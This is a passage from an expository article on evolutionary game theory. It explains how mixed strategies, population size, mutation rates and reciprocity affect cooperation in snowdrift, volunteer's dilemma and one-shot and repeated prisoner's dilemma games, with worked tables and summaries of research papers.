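| 3x + x² | 3.125 | 3.75 | 3.125 |
| 6x − 2x² | 3.125 | 3.00 | 3.125 |

With either cost, selection first moves a uniform population towards ½, whether it starts above or below. With the first cost, each extra unit of cooperation costs more than the last, so mutants on either side of ½ do worse and the population stays there.

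With the second cost, each extra unit costs less than the last, and mutants on either side of ½ do better than the residents. The population then splits into two diverging groups, in a process biologists call evolutionary branching. Once the groups reach 0 and 1, they are playing an ordinary snowdrift game with T = 5.5, R = 4, S = 1.5 and P = 0, and each makes up half the population. Everyone now averages 2.75, less than the 3 they earned before the split, although each step away from ½ benefited the players who took it.

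Molina and Earn show in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* how finite population size changes these games. In groups of n players drawn from a population of N, investment can settle only where the extra cost equals the extra benefit multiplied by (N − n)/(N − 1). This fraction accounts for the help an investor gives to competitors in the same group. With the first cost function above, the level at which investment settles falls from 0.5 in an infinite population to 0.44 in a population of ten and 0.1 in a population of three.

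Their formulas also show why a small population may fail to split. With the second cost function, mutants slightly away from ½ earn more than the residents only while they make up less than about a sixth of the population, and earn less after that, so selection helps them spread at first but opposes a complete takeover. Their advantage is also tiny, since a lone mutant at 0.6 in a large population earns 3.005 against the residents' 3. In a population of 100, chance will therefore often remove the minority before the groups have moved apart. Larger populations, stronger selection and bigger mutations all make a split more likely.

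Molina and Earn focus on the reverse case, in which selection opposes a mutant's entry but favours its takeover. In their example, 200 players form groups of five, and the benefit is the square of the total investment. When residents invest 0.257, a lone mutant that invests a slightly different amount earns less than the residents, but two or more mutants out-earn them because mutants gain from meeting each other. In 10 million simulations for each mutant level, mutants that invested close to the resident level took over more often than the 0.5% expected for a neutral mutant. In infinite-population theory, the stable level is almost the same, at 0.251.

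This example is less troubling than it looks, because evolution in small steps would not lead a population to 0.257. A population just below that level moves towards zero and one just above it moves further up, and the same is true of every resting level that meets Molina and Earn's condition. Their results support the infinite-population model when benefits diminish and costs accelerate, as with the first cost function. In that case, the intermediate level resists both entry and takeover in a sufficiently large population, under every selection process they consider.

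### When the whole population is one group

The correction (N − n)/(N − 1) is zero if everybody plays in the same group. Konrad and Morath (2020) study such a case in *The Volunteer's Dilemma in Finite Populations*. Everyone in a population of m players receives a benefit G if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer loses 1. Since G exceeds 1, a player who expects nobody else to volunteer does better by volunteering. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone volunteers with the same probability, which is 50% for two players with G = 2.

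Evolution in the single group doesn't settle at that equilibrium. A volunteer whose contribution is decisive gains G − 1, but everyone else gains G, so volunteering never improves a player's standing relative to the others. Konrad and Morath compare strategies two at a time in a Moran process with rare mutations, where fitness equals expected payoff. In every pairing, the population spends more than half its time playing the strategy that volunteers less.

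The formula for pure volunteers and pure non-volunteers gives these figures for G = 2.

| Players | Each player's chance of volunteering at equilibrium | Share of time when everyone is a volunteer type |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 16% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 0.2% |

Volunteering persists in small groups, but selection opposes it at every size. A larger benefit makes the fixed cost relatively less important. With ten players and G = 100, the volunteers' share of the time is 48%. As G increases, this share approaches the neutral value of 50% but never exceeds it.

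Konrad and Morath allow any probability of volunteering, but only two strategies compete at a time. They don't determine how often each probability would occur if mutants could appear anywhere between 0 and 1. Their ranking suggests that never volunteering would be the most common strategy, as full defection is in the donation game. A game whose equilibrium includes cooperation can therefore behave like a prisoner's dilemma when players compete only against the people they help.

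### Bacteria that burst

Some *Escherichia coli* carry genes for colicin, a toxin that kills most other strains, and for resistance to it. A cell that releases the toxin bursts and dies, which frees resources for its resistant relatives. *Evolution and Stability of Altruist Strategies in Microbial Games* (Adami, Schossau and Hintze, 2010) cites experiments in which only 1% to 5% of the carriers produce the toxin. Cells with the same genes act differently, as if each had drawn an action from a mixed strategy.

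Adami and colleagues model the contest between ordinary bacteria and toxin carriers. Ordinary bacteria earn 1 against their own kind and 0 against carriers. Carriers earn 1 − 2ω against their own kind, because each of their two genes reduces their payoff by ω. Against ordinary bacteria they earn 1 − 2ω + ε, where ε is the benefit of the toxin. The ordinary bacteria are the "cooperators" in this game, although the carriers are the ones that sacrifice themselves.

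The values of ω and ε determine which game the bacteria play. When ε is above 2ω, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if ω is below ½, and the carriers take over. It is a snowdrift game if ω is above ½. For example, ω = 0.6 and ε = 1.6 give an equilibrium in which one third of the bacteria are ordinary.

In simulations, 16,384 individuals each met four random opponents, and each update replaced 2% of the population. When individuals could evolve a probability of acting as ordinary bacteria, that probability moved to the predicted balance in the snowdrift range. But real bacteria are probably outside that range. Resistant cells are typically about 15% less fit than ordinary cells, although measurements range from 1% to 60%.

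With the typical growth penalty, mixing matters only when there is a third type, which is resistant but makes no toxin. This type outgrows the carriers because it lacks the toxin gene, which slows growth. Ordinary bacteria outgrow the resistant type because resistance also slows growth, and the carriers kill ordinary bacteria. With ω = 0.15 and ε = 1.5, the three types balance at 10% ordinary bacteria, 75% resistant non-producers and 15% carriers. If the toxin benefit is smaller, the cycles between pure types grow until two types die out in a finite population, usually leaving only the resistant non-producers. Adami and colleagues found that letting probabilities evolve stabilised such games.

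Here, mixing preserves strategies that finite populations of pure types lose. But adding the third type makes this a different game, in which toxin production is no longer the best reply to every strategy. The model also doesn't explain the 1% to 5% of carriers that burst. In the model, an individual acts as each type with some probability, whereas real carriers are always resistant and differ in whether they release the toxin.

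### Could mixing stabilise cooperation in the one-shot dilemma?

*How mixed strategies make a difference in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma* (2025), published in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, argues that mixed strategies help cooperation emerge and can stabilise some of it under conditions where it was previously thought impossible.

No positive level of cooperation is stable in the standard well-mixed game, so selection can favor partial cooperation only under a further condition. One such condition is assortment, a tendency for players to meet others with the same strategy. Suppose a player in an infinite population meets someone with the same strategy with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the stable levels of cooperation are as follows.

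| Probability r | Only full cooperators and full defectors | Any probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 67% |

Pure cooperators can invade a population of defectors only if r is above one third, but players who cooperate a little can do so once r is above one quarter. At r = 0.3, a lone full cooperator among defectors expects 0.9, while the defectors earn 1. A player who cooperates 15% of the time expects about 1.02. When two such players meet, one often cooperates while the other defects, and together they earn 5, compared with 2 if both defect. Mixing can therefore stabilise some cooperation where pure strategies cannot, without relying on chance in a finite population. At r = 0.5, mixing reduces cooperation, because pure types would cooperate fully.

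The difference comes from these particular payoffs. In the donation game, both kinds of strategy have the same threshold, r = c/b, with no cooperation below it and full cooperation above it.

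## Can randomised responses sustain cooperation when the game is repeated?

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can base its decision to help on what the other did before, which can make cooperation more profitable than defection. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium but no longer the only one, and in some finite populations selection favours cooperation by a wide margin. Randomised responses help mainly by letting players forgive mistakes without becoming easy to exploit. In the models with the most cooperation, players also adopt new strategies at random fairly often, and larger populations can then cooperate more than small ones.

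### What a response changes

A player using the reactive strategy (p, q) cooperates with probability p if the partner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability q if the partner defected. Permanent defection is (0, 0) and unconditional cooperation is (1, 1). Tit-for-tat, which won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, is (1, 0) and starts by cooperating. Generous tit-for-tat is (1, q), so it forgives a defection with probability q.

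Suppose that a player cooperates in a share x of the rounds of a very long donation game. A partner with a reactive strategy then cooperates in a share q + (p − q)x, and the player's average payoff per round is

b[q + (p − q)x] − cx

As x rises, this payoff changes at the rate b(p − q) − c. In the one-shot game the rate was −c, because the partner could not respond. In the repeated game, cooperating more often raises the payoff if p − q exceeds c/b, which is one third for b = 3 and c = 1. A partner who cooperates half the time regardless has p = q, so the best reply is still to defect. Randomising can therefore sustain cooperation only if the probability of cooperating depends on what the other player does.

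The best reply to permanent defection is to defect, so a population of permanent defectors is in equilibrium. So is a population playing tit-for-tat, if the game lasts long enough. The folk theorem shows that sufficiently long games have equilibria at every level of cooperation between these two. How much a population will cooperate can't be predicted from the equilibria alone, because it depends on how easily the population moves from one to another.

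### How many rounds does tit-for-tat need?

Tit-for-tat loses c to a permanent defector in the first round and nothing after that. Two tit-for-tat players earn b − c from each other in every round. By the one-third law, selection favours the takeover of a large population of defectors by a single tit-for-tat player if, over m rounds,

m(b − c) − 2c > b

so m must exceed (b + 2c)/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1 this is 2.5, so three rounds are enough. In a population of only ten, the exact weak-selection condition requires four.

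The law assumes weak selection. The table gives the exact chance that a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population with 99 defectors under Fermi imitation, with payoffs summed over rounds and averaged over partners. For comparison, a neutral mutant has a 1% chance of taking over.

| Rounds per game | β = 0.001 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95% | 0.0004% |
| 2 | 0.98% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.01% | 0.68% |
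| 4 | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1.24% | 4.7% |

Stronger selection hurts tit-for-tat in short games and helps it in long ones. The first tit-for-tat player always earns less than the defectors, and tit-for-tat earns more only when its share of a large population exceeds c/[(b − c)(m − 1)]. This threshold is a quarter of the population with three rounds but only 6% with ten, which tit-for-tat can reach by chance fairly easily among 100 players. In a population of tit-for-tat players playing ten rounds, a lone defector earns 3 per game while the others earn about 20, so it has practically no chance of spreading.

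### A cycle that lingers at tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is vulnerable to drift towards unconditional cooperation. In a population without defectors, unconditional cooperators behave like tit-for-tat players and earn the same payoff, so their numbers can grow by chance. If they become common, defectors can exploit them.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that finite populations cycle from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Always defecting was the only strict equilibrium in their model, yet the population could spend almost all its time at tit-for-tat.

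A calculation for ten rounds, 100 players, β = 0.1 and rare mutations shows how this is possible.

| Population | Mutant | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | Tit-for-tat | 4.7% |
| Tit-for-tat | Unconditional cooperation | 1% |
| Unconditional cooperation | Permanent defection | 64% |

The population leaves tit-for-tat only by slow drift, and leaves the other two states faster. If all mutations are equally likely, it spends 82% of its time at tit-for-tat, 17% at permanent defection and 1% at unconditional cooperation, so players cooperate 83% of the time. The neutral benchmark in this model is 67% rather than one half, because two of the three strategies cooperate with their own kind. Selection therefore raises cooperation by 16 percentage points.

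For cooperation to last, games must be long enough, as García and Traulsen note about the 2005 result. The "complexity cost" that Imhof and colleagues subtracted from tit-for-tat's payoff, for the effort of remembering the partner's last move, must also be small. In the calculation above, a cost of 0.1 per ten-round game, out of a payoff of 20, lowers average cooperation to 74%. A cost of 0.8 lowers it to 23%, because unconditional cooperators then displace tit-for-tat through selection instead of drift.

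The last condition is that the population must not be too large for the strength of selection. With β = 0.1 and no complexity cost, the population spends 82% of its time at tit-for-tat when it has 100 players, 50% when it has 1,000 and 8% when it has 2,000. At any population size, tit-for-tat needs about 6% of the players to get ahead of the defectors. That is six players in a population of 100 but 120 in a population of 2,000, and drift is much less likely to take tit-for-tat from one player to 120 than from one to six.

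If mutations are more frequent, the cycle can also occur in an infinite population. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied such a population playing an endless game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Without mutation, any positive complexity cost led to permanent defection. Adding one-way mutation from any one of the three strategies to any other could produce stable cycles with substantial cooperation. In their most fully worked example, the population reached either the cycle or permanent defection, depending on the starting mix of strategies.

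Chance can also cause cycles in a finite population where an infinite one would settle down. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) analyses ten-round games in which the infinite population spirals in towards a fixed mix of the three strategies. In a finite population, random births and deaths keep pushing the mix away from that point, so it keeps cycling around the point.

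### From three strategies to a continuum of responses

In *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of direct reciprocity* (2010), Lorens Imhof and Martin Nowak extended the analysis to all reactive strategies. Their algorithm starts with a population in which everyone uses the same p and q. It draws a mutant from anywhere in the square of possible strategies and calculates the mutant's fixation probability in a Moran process. With that probability, the whole population switches to the mutant's strategy; otherwise it keeps its current one. Then the algorithm draws the next mutant. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* contrasts this with adaptive dynamics, an older method in which mutants differ only infinitesimally from the residents and the population follows a fixed path.

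The process is the repeated-game counterpart of the rare-mutation calculation for levels of cooperation. In that calculation, the population spent most of its time near full defection. In the repeated game, it can linger either among strategies that rarely forgive or start cooperating, or among generous versions of tit-for-tat.

To find out which strategies move the population between these places, Imhof and Nowak removed a small region of the square so that no mutant could come from it. They called these tests "knock-out experiments", after the practice of disabling a gene to see what it does. They concluded that tit-for-tat only weakly promotes the emergence of cooperation, whereas unconditional cooperation strongly promotes the emergence of defection.

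The second result makes sense because strategies with p = 1 cooperate fully with one another, so a population can drift from a low q to a high one with no loss of payoff. Once q exceeds 1 − c/b, a player who always defects earns more than the residents. Removing the most forgiving strategies prevents this route to defection.

Imhof and Nowak also reconsidered how forgiving the best strategy should be. The older answer was to forgive as often as possible without letting a lone defector profit, which gives q = 1 − c/b. In a finite population this is too much. A strategy (1, q) earns more than permanent defection only if its share of the population exceeds

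qc/[(b − c)(1 − q)]

At the old limit that share is 100%, so the strategy can never win from a minority. It risk-dominates permanent defection only if q is below (b − c)/(b + c). By the one-third law, a single forgiving player has a better than neutral chance of taking over a large population of defectors only if q is below (b − c)/(b + 2c). With c = 1, the three limits are as follows.

| Benefit b | A lone defector cannot profit | Risk-dominates defection | Favoured to replace defection |
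|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 5% | 3% |

When helping is only slightly worthwhile, players can afford to forgive only rarely.

### When does randomness itself help?

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate in every round if neither makes a mistake. But tit-for-tat never forgives, so if one player defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident occurs. In a long game, two players with the same reactive strategy cooperate in a share q/(1 − p + q) of rounds, where p is the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and q is the probability of cooperating after the other defects. If each response goes wrong one time in 10,000, tit-for-tat has p = 0.9999 and q = 0.0001, and the players cooperate in 50% of rounds. Raising q to 0.04, which means forgiving one defection in 25, increases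 this to 99.75%.

A deterministic reactive strategy forgives defection either always or never. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, accordingly found that randomness increased cooperation among reactive strategies when the cost of helping was low. A memory-one strategy also responds to the player's own last move, so it has four probabilities of cooperating. Randomness made little difference to memory-one strategies at low costs because a deterministic rule already worked well. This rule, win-stay, lose-shift, repeats the last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. When the cost was high, randomness could again increase cooperation.

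Against a permanent defector, win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round, which gives the defector an average of b/2 per round. Players who use this strategy earn b − c per round with each other, so they can resist defectors only if b is more than twice c. Below that ratio, players with short memories need a strategy that occasionally forgives defection.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* shows the same pattern on a larger scale. With memory-one strategies whose probabilities could vary continuously, populations of 1,000 reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tested. When each probability had to be practically 0 or 1, only 16 strategies remained and populations mostly failed to reach it. Longer memory can replace randomness, since players who remembered two rounds succeeded even with this restriction, which still left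 them 65,536 strategies.

In *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, players choose how much to cooperate in each round, in response to their partner's level of cooperation, rather than cooperating at random. A generous strategy earns the maximum payoff against itself, but uncooperative strategies can always invade at the equilibrium.

### Mutation as a help to cooperation

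Until recently, most work on repeated games assumed that mutations are very rare, which makes the calculations much easier. Under that assumption, populations with reactive or memory-one strategies cooperate little unless the benefit is at least twice the cost. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) found that the low cooperation was largely a result of this assumption.

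Simulated populations of 100 and 200 players played endless donation games, each player against everyone else, with β = 10 and payoffs averaged per round. In each generation, a player adopted a random strategy with probability u, the mutation rate, and otherwise compared itself with a random role model. For 100 players with reactive strategies, the best mutation rates were between 1% and 3%. For memory-one strategies, they were between 3% and 5%. At these rates, cooperation reached high levels even when the cost was more than half the benefit.

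When the mutation rate u is 1, everyone picks strategies at random and average cooperation is exactly one half, the neutral value. As u fell, cooperation first dropped to nearly zero, then jumped to nearly 100% at around u = 0.1, and returned almost to zero by about u = 0.0001. In the successful range, average cooperation was well above one half, so selection favoured it by the strictest measure used for the one-shot game, which partial cooperation in that game never meets.

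To see why, Tkadlec and colleagues reduced the model to three strategies, permanent defection, unconditional cooperation and a generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1, and set the benefit to 1 and the cost to 0.7. Players cooperated about 90% of the time when u was between about 2.5% and 6%. When u was below 0.4%, almost everyone defected almost all the time.

Mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It keeps introducing generous players into a population of defectors, and they sometimes become numerous enough to benefit from one another. It also keeps introducing a few defectors into a population of generous players. These defectors prevent the drift towards unconditional cooperation, because an unconditional cooperator loses 0.7 per round to each defector it meets, while a generous player loses only 0.07.

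The second effect is strong even when defectors are rare, so a few defectors help protect cooperation by making it harder for unconditional cooperators to take over. If mutation keeps 1% of the population defecting, the generous players earn 0.0063 more than unconditional cooperators. With β = 10 and 100 players, this small lead cuts a lone unconditional cooperator's chance of taking over from 1% to about 0.01%.

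When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced the unconditional cooperators with a second copy of permanent defection, cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate. This agrees with the knock-out experiments, where the most generous strategy did the most damage to cooperation. Further simulations suggested that random differences in behaviour could also increase cooperation, even when nobody inherited or copied them.

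Such mutation rates may be realistic for human learning. Tkadlec and colleagues cite estimates from experiments in which people tried new behaviour far more often than in rare-mutation models.

### Why a larger population can help

In the one-shot game, cooperation on the continuum survives because drift is strong, so it fades as the population grows. In a repeated game, drift destroys cooperation by making reciprocators too lenient, and a larger population weakens that drift. In the example with 1% defectors, an unconditional cooperator has almost no chance of taking over a population of 1,000, because the same small disadvantage acts at 999 stages instead of 99.

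This works only if mutation continues at a steady rate as the population grows. If mutations are very rare, there are usually no defectors to keep the reciprocators strict. Tkadlec and colleagues proved that, in their three-strategy model, very large populations then spend almost all their time defecting. The calculation in which tit-for-tat did worse with 2,000 players than with 100 also assumed very rare mutations.

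Large populations also produce more mutants. In *Simple evolution*, mutation sets each of a memory-one strategy's four probabilities to its lowest value a third of the time and to its highest value another third. One mutant in 81 is therefore tit-for-tat, apart from the small error rate. Such a mutant appears about every eight generations in a population of 1,000 with a mutation rate of 1%, but only about every 8,000 generations in a population of 100 with a mutation rate of 0.01%.

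The simulations covered populations of up to 100,000. To see what changed with size, the study counted a population as cooperative from when its average payoff passed 90% of the maximum until it fell below 70%. In donation games with a high cost, such as 95% of the benefit, populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. With 1,000 players and β = 100, the share of time they spent in each state depended on the mutation rate.

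| Mutation rate | Where the population spent its time |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Mostly defection, some cooperation |
| 0.5% to 5% | Nearly all in cooperation |
| Above 5% | Nearly all in between |

With 100 players, more mutation shortened cooperative periods. With 500 or 1,000, it either lengthened them or had no effect on their length, until mutation overwhelmed selection. *Simple evolution* attributes the result in larger populations to greater diversity among reciprocators, which slows their drift towards unconditional cooperation. In small populations, the same diversity disrupts cooperation.

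These results also depend on strong selection. Players in the simulations compared payoffs from very few games, often one with a partner they chose and, on average, one more with a player who chose them. The resulting noise didn't prevent cooperation, and increasing the number of partners didn't change the results.

### No equilibrium is safe

Average cooperation can be high even if no cooperative strategy is stable. Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen argue in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be destabilised by a sequence of mutants. The first mutant does as well as the residents and spreads by drift. Its presence gives a second mutant an advantage it would not have had against the original residents. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. For example, unconditional cooperators can spread by drift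 in a population playing tit-for-tat, which allows defectors to invade.

Permanent defection can be displaced in the same way. "Suspicious" tit-for-tat defects in the first round and copies its partner afterwards. Among permanent defectors it always defects, so it can spread by drift. Once it is common, ordinary tit-for-tat can invade without the barrier it faces among permanent defectors. When the two meet, they take turns cooperating, and with b = 3, c = 1 and ten rounds each earns 10 per game, while two suspicious players earn nothing from each other.

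Since populations can leave every equilibrium, the average level of cooperation depends on how quickly they leave each one. *In and out of equilibrium II* assumes a small payoff penalty for more complex strategies, which can change these rates. Permanent defection is the simplest strategy, so more complex strategies that behave the same way no longer spread by drift, and any mutant must reach a minimum share of the population before it can grow. The cooperative equilibria lack this protection against indirect invasion. Even so, average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and its level without the penalty, depending on the size of the penalty and of the population.

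This is a serious objection to claims that a particular strategy "wins", but not to the finding that cooperation is common. A population that cooperates for 95% of the time and then collapses has no stable cooperative strategy, but it still cooperates far more than any population in the one-shot game.

### How much depends on the modeller's choices

The choice of strategies in the 2005 model favoured cooperation, since two of the three cooperate with their own kind. García and Traulsen instead included all eight deterministic strategies that specify a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. When mutations were rare and equally likely between any two strategies, tit-for-tat was by far the most common strategy over a wide range of selection intensities, and permanent defection was the most common only when selection was very strong.

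When each mutation could change only one of the three instructions, permanent defection overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower selection intensity. The two strategies differ in two instructions, so a defector can no longer produce a tit-for-tat player in a single step and must go through an intermediate such as suspicious tit-for-tat. The route back to defection is also longer. Tit-for-tat can still become unconditional cooperation in one step, but unconditional cooperation differs from permanent defection in all three instructions. Because both routes are longer, the number of steps alone doesn't explain why cooperation fell.

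In Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami's *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2010), probabilities of cooperating evolved like genes. Populations ended in either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, how fast new players replaced old ones, and memory. *Simple evolution* makes mutants with probabilities near 0 or 1 more likely, on the grounds that the most relevant strategies lie there. That may be sensible for rules people can easily describe, but it makes tit-for-tat much more common among mutants than a uniform draw would.

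A complete set of strategies doesn't guarantee cooperation either. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-shot donation game in which players can first send a free, non-binding signal that they intend to cooperate. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the partner signals and what to do if they don't, which again makes eight deterministic strategies. An earlier model allowed only four of them.

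In a well-mixed population, silent permanent defection was the most common of the eight strategies across the range of settings analysed. Responding to a signal achieves little there because defectors can send it as easily as cooperators. In a repeated game, the partner's last move is more informative because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c. On a lattice with all eight strategies, cooperation remained high up to a dilemma strength of about r = 0.3, compared with 0.15 with only four, provided that reading signals reduced payoffs only slightly. One of the strategies omitted from the set of four, which stays silent and cooperates only with silent partners, sustained a cycle in which cooperators repeatedly regained ground from defectors.

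### Do people randomise?

All these models let players randomise, but people might follow fixed rules. It is hard to tell which they do from their moves in a repeated game, because the same sequence of moves can come from coin tosses or from a complicated deterministic rule. For *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Julian Romero and Yaroslav Rosokha therefore asked participants to specify their strategies, including any randomisation, and found that a majority used mixed strategies.

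With experience, however, participants mixed less and moved towards three deterministic rules: tit-for-tat, permanent defection and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the partner defects and then never cooperates again. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger can sustain full cooperation when nobody makes mistakes, but both always respond to a defection by defecting.

People do randomise, but the experiment gives only limited support to models in which generous tit-for-tat prevails. Some of the early randomising may have been exploration, which is closer to mutation than to a settled policy of forgiveness. An experiment that reversed some of participants' moves could distinguish exploration from forgiveness. If people randomise to forgive, those who face frequent errors should keep randomising after they gain experience.
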